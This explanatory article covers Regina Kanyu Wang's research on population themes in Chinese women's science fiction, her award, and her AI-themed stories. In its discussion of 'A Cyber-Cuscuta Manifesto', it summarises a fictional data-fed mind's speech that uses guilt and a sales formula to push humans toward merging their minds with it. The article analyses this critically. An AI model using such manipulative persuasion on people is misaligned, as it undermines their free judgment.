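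From about 1980, the Chinese state limited most urban couples to one child, arguing that a poor country could not get richer per head while its population grew so fast. It dropped the rule at the end of 2015 and now encourages births because the workforce is shrinking. In "Growth, Resource, Population", published in *Science Fiction Studies* in 2025, Wang argues that this history shaped women writers "at socio-economic and psycho-physiological levels" and that they made population a central theme of their fiction. The authorities enforced the one-child rule largely through women's bodies, by contraception, sterilisation and abortion, which is presumably what "psycho-physiological" refers to.

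She also connects growth with gender, writing that these stories "challenge the simplistic masculine pursuit of unlimited growth". The article opens and closes with Ursula K. Le Guin's thoughts on the utopian imagination, so Wang seems to want the stories to suggest other ways to live as well as criticize the current one.

Wang Jinkang's "Reincarnated Giant" (2005), a story by a man, has all three corners in it. The curator Angela Chan described it at the 2021 roundtable. A very rich old man, afraid of dying, has doctors move his mind into a baby's body so that he can keep control of his business empire. The baby does not stop growing. He consumes the nation's food and exhausts one wet nurse after another, on contracts designed to favour him. Eventually he is as big as a mountain, and the weight of his own head kills him. Chan read this as a metaphor for unsustainable growth. It also works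 as a story about population, since a society renews itself when the old make room for the young, and this man keeps his own place while taking a baby's as well.

Chi Hui, a woman born in 1984, covers similar material in "Insect Nest" (2008). The story is set on a planet where every child is a girl, and each girl carries her future partner, a small humanoid tree, in a flower pot until he is grown. The couple later merge into one giant insect. Human colonists disturb this peaceful society. In "Reincarnated Giant", the wet nurses are another resource the giant uses up, while in "Insect Nest" every girl's life is organised around raising the next generation. If this difference held across many stories, it would be good evidence that women write about population differently from men.

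### The SFRA award

The international Science Fiction Research Association (SFRA) gave the article its Innovative Research Award in 2026, at a conference at Michigan State University. Three judges chose it and gave honourable mentions to three other essays. SFRA Review's *SFRA Awards Presented at the 2026 "Into the Slipstream"* (2026) prints their reasons. Sümeyra Buran, who chaired the committee, praised Wang for connecting sociological data with literary imagination. Agnieszka Kotwasińska valued her attention to the lives of the writers, who came of age under the one-child policy. Ciarán Kavanagh liked the mixture of methods and thought scholars could also apply the triangle to the futures that governments project when they assume that growth must be permanent.

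Kavanagh's suggestion may be the most useful of the three, because it does not depend on the writers being women. Official plans include growth targets, resource budgets and population forecasts, and a critic could ask which of these is sacrificed in any plan, just as in any story.

In her reply, Wang thanked Cara Healey, who reviewed the article, and Veronica Hollinger, who edited it for the journal and was the prize's first winner, in 1990. Wang believed she was the first winner from China and the third from Asia.

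### One reader and her colleagues

The prize was for innovation, and the judges did not discuss in their published reasons whether another scholar with the same 300 stories would draw the same triangle. Differing readings of Hao Jingfang's novel *Vagabonds* give some reason to doubt it. Wang has written two studies of the novel, reading it through Daoism and, in the Chinese one, ecofeminism. Two other members of the 2021 roundtable, Yen Ooi and Frederike Schneider-Vielsäcker, used it as an example of fiction that reinforces gender stereotypes. Both readings may be right, but they would lead to different entries under "key themes". The usual check is to have a second reader code a sample of the stories without seeing the first reader's entries, then count how often the two agree.

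Wang found the triangle in the stories, so testing it would require different ones. The plan for the project she worked on, written before she arrived, already listed demographic change. She was therefore likely to notice population as a theme, though that doesn't make the theme false.

A larger gap is that the database includes no men. It can show that population often comes up in women's stories, but not that it comes up more often than in men's. "Reincarnated Giant" is one counterexample, by an author born in 1948 whom Wang counts among the genre's leading men. Criticism of growth is also not limited to women's writing. *The Sacrificial Altar*, a University of Cape Town thesis, examines how contemporary Chinese SF writers in general question the idea that economic growth is the only aim of a nation or company. Wang's argument therefore needs a comparison group to support the word "masculine",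 ideally men who grew up under the same policy.

Schneider-Vielsäcker explained one part of the pattern differently. She attributed the prevalence of mothers in women's SF to a patriarchal society whose norms some women writers have absorbed. The birth policy and patriarchal norms could both contribute, and a list of themes can't separate their effects. Ma warned that critics read men who write about suffering bodies as writing about the nation, but assume that women who do so are writing about themselves. Wang's triangle partly avoids this problem because it treats women's stories as arguments about the economy, though her explanation of where the stories come from still relies on the writers' own lives.

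Interviews are an obvious way to learn what motivated a writer, and Wang was unusually well placed to get them after more than a decade as a fan, writer and seller of other people's stories. An outsider would have struggled to reach 53 people in the field or to follow their shop talk. But some of them had reason to be polite to her, because she edited anthologies that could bring a writer her first English readers and, around 2023, was vice chair of the association that gives the Xingyun Awards. It is also hard to find people who gave up on SF or never got published through professional contacts. When Wang told Dawn in 2023 that women do not tend to feel unequally treated, she meant women who had got started as writers, and those who had not might well answer differently. Still, her own doubts about equality in the field show that she does not simply repeat what writers tell her.

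She also belongs to the group she studies. The Konfuzius-Institut Heidelberg's lecture announcement, *New Wonders of a Nonbinary Universe*, lists her among the new generation of women and nonbinary authors, so a complete database of the field would have to include her stories. She acknowledged this when she accepted the prize, and added that she is an only child, like many of the writers in the article.

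Wang says that most of the interviews will soon be in CoFUTURES's media library, where other scholars will be able to check her interpretations against them. If she also published her database, they could recode its 300 stories and add some by men.

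## Artificial intelligence in her stories and current research

Wang stayed at Oslo after her doctorate and turned to AI. She told the University of California Press that her postdoctoral work there is about the arrival of AI in everyday routines and the way it alters people's ideas of life, intelligence and technology. She placed the work where science fiction and reality meet. Her description did not mention a department, project, dates or publications. HKW's June 2025 biography lists AI among her research fields. While she was a doctoral student, she appeared on The Good Robot, a podcast on feminism and technology. That episode, *Science Fiction in Translation with Regina Kanyu Wang and Emily Jin*, introduces her as a specialist in gender and the environment.

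The Faculty of Humanities at the University of Oslo is funding HumAIn, a humanities hub on AI, from 2024 to 2028. The university says the hub studies the stories that surround AI and creates new ones. It also advertised a three-year postdoctoral fellowship associated with HumAIn, in the department where Wang had been a doctoral fellow. Neither the university's description of the hub nor the advertisement names Wang, and she did not mention the hub when she described her work, so it is only a guess that she got the fellowship.

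Her role in *Polyfora*, the CoFUTURES journal, is just as unclear. Wang advertised it on Bluesky but did not say that she edits it or has any other role in it. Academics often share calls for journals that their colleagues run.

Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination published one of Wang's stories in 2020 and interviewed her later that year. By February 2022, NYU Shanghai was describing her as an Applied Imagination Fellow at Arizona State. NYU Shanghai's Center for Artificial Intelligence and Culture hosted a talk by her that month, although she spoke about gender and nature. Most of her writing about AI up to then had been fiction.

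### A machine that corrects speech

In "The Language Sheath" (2019), a language-technology company called Babel is building a translator for Kemorean, the language of an invented country. It hires a linguist, Ilsa, to record the speech that the system needs. The sheath is a filter on the translator's output. Whether someone speaks English or Kemorean full of mistakes, the listener hears only "Standard Model Kemorean". The story has no thinking machine, and the filter has no aims of its own, so the aims that matter are Ilsa's and Babel's.

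Ilsa wants to save her language, Kemorean. The government has promoted English for more than a decade to attract trade, and she resents the foreigners who come to Kemor and expect the locals to speak it. Kemorean is declining in her own home too. Her teenage son, Yakk, was sent by his father to an international school, where English became his first language. Ilsa later insisted on a Kemorean school, but he still makes constant mistakes in the language. He has a recurring nightmare in which circles of people surround him and repeat his mother's lectures about respecting Kemorean.

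When Yakk learns what the sheath does, he asks Ilsa, in clumsy Kemorean, whether she is tampering with everyone's words. She calls it "embellishment" and says the content will not change. An earlier scene gives good reason to doubt her. Yakk comes home to find her crying, hugs her and tells her in English not to cry, but she only stares at him. When he repeats it in Kemorean, she hugs him tighter. The content was the same both times, but she responded to his choice of language. If the sheath had been running, she would have heard perfect Kemorean from the start and never known he had made the effort.

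Ooi explains the harm with the critic Rey Chow's argument that colonised people may end up copying a stereotype of themselves instead of the coloniser. On this reading, Ilsa's notion of good Kemorean becomes the stereotype, and she gives it to Babel to package and sell. People who speak Kemorean badly benefit because others will finally understand them, but they lose any way of sounding like themselves. By the end, Ilsa herself has a condition that Yakk blames on Babel, but she still asks him whether he has thanked Hanson, the executive in charge of the project.

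Ilsa believes that a true Kemorean should speak only Kemorean. Wang, by contrast, says in her 2025 essay that she attaches herself to both Chinese and English without belonging to either, and follows no tradition completely.

The English text of the story may have gone through a human version of the sheath's process. Wang's co-translator, Emily Jin, said on The Good Robot that Wang drafted some of her *Clarkesworld* stories in English and that Jin then refined the drafts by checking them against the Chinese. Jin described this as a continuing conversation between the two of them, which the sheath does not offer anyone in Kemor.

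### A creature that feeds on data

"A Cyber-Cuscuta Manifesto" (2020) is told almost entirely by a non-human mind. Wang wrote the story in English for Us in Flux, an Arizona State University series that brought science fiction writers together with scientists. Cuscuta, or dodder, is a parasitic plant that winds itself around other plants. The cyber-cuscuta live on the internet and feed on data.

*Building the Infrastructure of US/China Futures* (Hageman, 2021) summarises a story by Wang in which people all over the world are waiting for an online meeting when a face "like billions of faces merged into one" appears on their screens and makes a speech. The cyber-cuscuta germinated during a pandemic, in the mass of words, photos and videos that people were posting. They take public data apart, recombine it and draw energy from turning it into organised information. This part is fantasy, since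 a real computer uses energy when it sorts data. The cyber-cuscuta object to being thought of as parasites, saying that they keep cyberspace from sliding into chaos in return for the data humans supply.

The idea came partly from the microbiome, the community of microbes in the human body. DiCaglio (2021) reports in *Our Viral Companions* that Wang discussed it with the scientist Athena Aktipis in a conversation that accompanied the story. Some gut microbes feed on sugar and others on fat or fibre, and the cyber-cuscuta likewise split into kinds that digest different sorts of information. The comparison also allows for harm, since microbes can make their host ill.

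Humans first attack the cyber-cuscuta with computer viruses. When that fails, they shut down the global internet without warning. Within three days many of the cyber-cuscuta have stopped functioning, some species have vanished, and many people have killed themselves. The attempt to destroy the cyber-cuscuta makes them conscious. Ooi (2021), in *Nature Will Prevail*, quotes the speech in which they say that this was when they "came to understand ourselves as life".

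They now want humans to let them into their minds, arguing that neural signals are no different from electronic ones. They also say that humanity's data already contains a way to leave the ruined Earth, which only they can unlock, and they offer to travel to the stars with humans. The whole account, including who died, comes from one side in a negotiation. Ooi notices that the speech follows a marketing formula. The speakers spend most of it on why people should listen, then ask them to act, and only hint at what they are selling, which is complete assimilation. Hageman points to a different weakness, which is that the speakers scold humans for neglecting the Earth and then recommend abandoning it. The speech ends with the question "So, fellow symbiont, what do you say?" The story then addresses the reader as "you", who begins to type, and it stops before the answer.

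The two critics disagree about whether this story is about AI. Hageman reads it as a story about big data and AI, while Ooi praises Wang for inventing a biological being instead, because data is only its food and no computer has to come to life. The plot supports Ooi's reading, since nobody designed or owns the cyber-cuscuta. But they resemble the chatbots that became popular a few years later because they learn from whatever people have put online. They concede that all their new information comes from humans and that they have only reorganised it.

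Hageman taught the story to first-year students at Luther College in Iowa in September 2020 and gave them about twenty-five minutes to write a reply to the speech. Teams of students then sorted the replies into acceptances and refusals, and no team needed a neutral category. The speech also calls humans parasites on the Earth, and the students who responded to that accusation mostly agreed with it. One class is limited evidence, but it suggests that the speech's appeal to guilt is effective.

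Wang had a practical reason for choosing such a narrator. In the 王 essay, she explains that she began writing fiction in English around 2018 and that all of it has non-human main characters, including a robot boy and an island. It is livelier than her Chinese fiction, which she calls pessimistic and heavy. A non-human narrator accounted for her unusual English and hid that she could not get inside a character's mind in English the way she could in Chinese. She told Hageman's students that she had deliberately left some of the wording awkward, which suits a speaker trying to convey ideas across many languages. The cyber-cuscuta's strangeness therefore probably comes at least as much from Wang's writing in a second language as from any theory of how a machine would think.

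### An AI alone on Mars

The title character of "Zhurong on Mars" (2022) is an AI system that people put to work and later left behind. Wang wrote the story in Chinese for the magazine *Frontiers* (天涯). The English translation came out in 2024 in *Machine Decision Is Not Final*, a book on China and the history and future of AI, according to Zhang's list of award finalists. In the Chinese text, Wang refers to Zhurong as 伊, a genderless literary pronoun, and the translator, S. Qiouyi Lu, used "e" and "em" in English.

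The opening, printed in Urbanomic's *Zhurong on Mars*, explains how the AI came to run a city. The Waste lies under a dome near Olympus Mons and was once the third-largest airport in the solar system. Its economy depended on designing nanomachines (microscopic robots) and selling them to other planets. Zhurong's first job was to assign work to groups of these machines. The city got its oxygen by splitting carbon dioxide with lasers, its water by melting and filtering underground ice, and its metals from the rocks. It used some of the metal to make more nanomachines.

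Zhurong always met the quotas early, so people kept adding tasks. They handed over traffic and climate control, then the choice of music and scents for public places, permission for ships to dock, and the watering of the gardens. Each new task brought more computing power and more complex data, which Zhurong used to improve the algorithms. As the results improved, people handed over more responsibility. The residents gained comfort and gave up control task by task, though nobody decided to put an AI in charge of the city and Zhurong did not scheme to get the job.

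Then the humans leave Mars and Zhurong stays to guard the Waste. With nobody to set quotas, it becomes harder to say what e wants. From the Heart of Europe's *Hugos 2023* quotes a later passage in which Zhurong has used the resources the humans left behind and greatly increased the entropy, or disorder, of Olympus Mons. E wonders whether this makes em a form of life.

Zhurong's reasoning draws on an idea from physics, that living things maintain their own order by making their surroundings more disordered. This is a poor test of life because fire also consumes fuel and increases disorder. Wang may have had this in mind, since Zhurong is the Chinese god of fire. The situation also fits the GRP Triangle, a scheme she published three years later. The Waste still has resources and a system able to expand, but its population is zero, so nobody is left to use what the machines produce.

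Writers have long told stories about machines that outlast their makers, and From the Heart of Europe compares this one with earlier examples by Roger Zelazny and Brian Aldiss. The reviewer thought it "rather deep for such a short piece". Wang's main additions are the setting on Mars and the Chinese mythology.

### What Wang has said herself

In an interview for The Imagination Desk (2020), an audio series from the same Arizona State centre, Wang discussed how she makes her portrayals of AI nuanced and complex. She spoke more generally about technology on The Good Robot, whose hosts, Kerry McInerney and Eleanor Drage, ask guests what good technology is. Wang first said it should be unbiased, inclusive and not forced on people. She then corrected herself, saying that to be fair to everyone, a technology has to favour those who need extra care, such as children, women, and disabled or elderly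 people. She added that discussions of technology tend instead to reduce each person to an abstract figure.

She also rejected the common saying that the times will abandon anyone who cannot adapt, because "not everyone can or should adapt". By including "should", she goes beyond a plea for accessible design and defends people who could use a new technology but would rather not. In her story "A Record of Lost Time", characters in that position suffer from a device they have never used. She added that good technology should benefit everyone, ecologically as well as socially, but did not say how to choose when it helps one group at another's expense.

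In that episode, it was Jin who said that stories about robot overlords were becoming less common and hoped that writers would stop treating robots as secondary beings.

In her video call with Hageman's class, Wang asked the students how often they had accepted a user agreement without reading it. She said that people in China do the same and start to worry only when a company misuses their data. She also said that living among nearly 1.4 billion people makes a person feel safer, because one individual seems so insignificant. That may well be how people feel, but being one of so many is weak protection, because software can search the records of a whole population as readily as those of a village, and the cyber-cuscuta read everything that anyone makes public.

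When she announced a prize on Bluesky in March 2025, Wang wished that humans, other living things and "silicon-based consciousnesses" might share the planet's future. The wish was celebratory, and she did not claim that any existing AI is conscious.

Wang has no known public position on AI safety or regulation. Her closest statement is a remark on The Good Robot that all of a technology's results and risks should be considered, which applies to technology in general. Her fiction does not establish her view either. The cyber-cuscuta argue for merging human minds with digital ones, but they would benefit greatly from the merger, and Wang leaves readers to decide how to respond.
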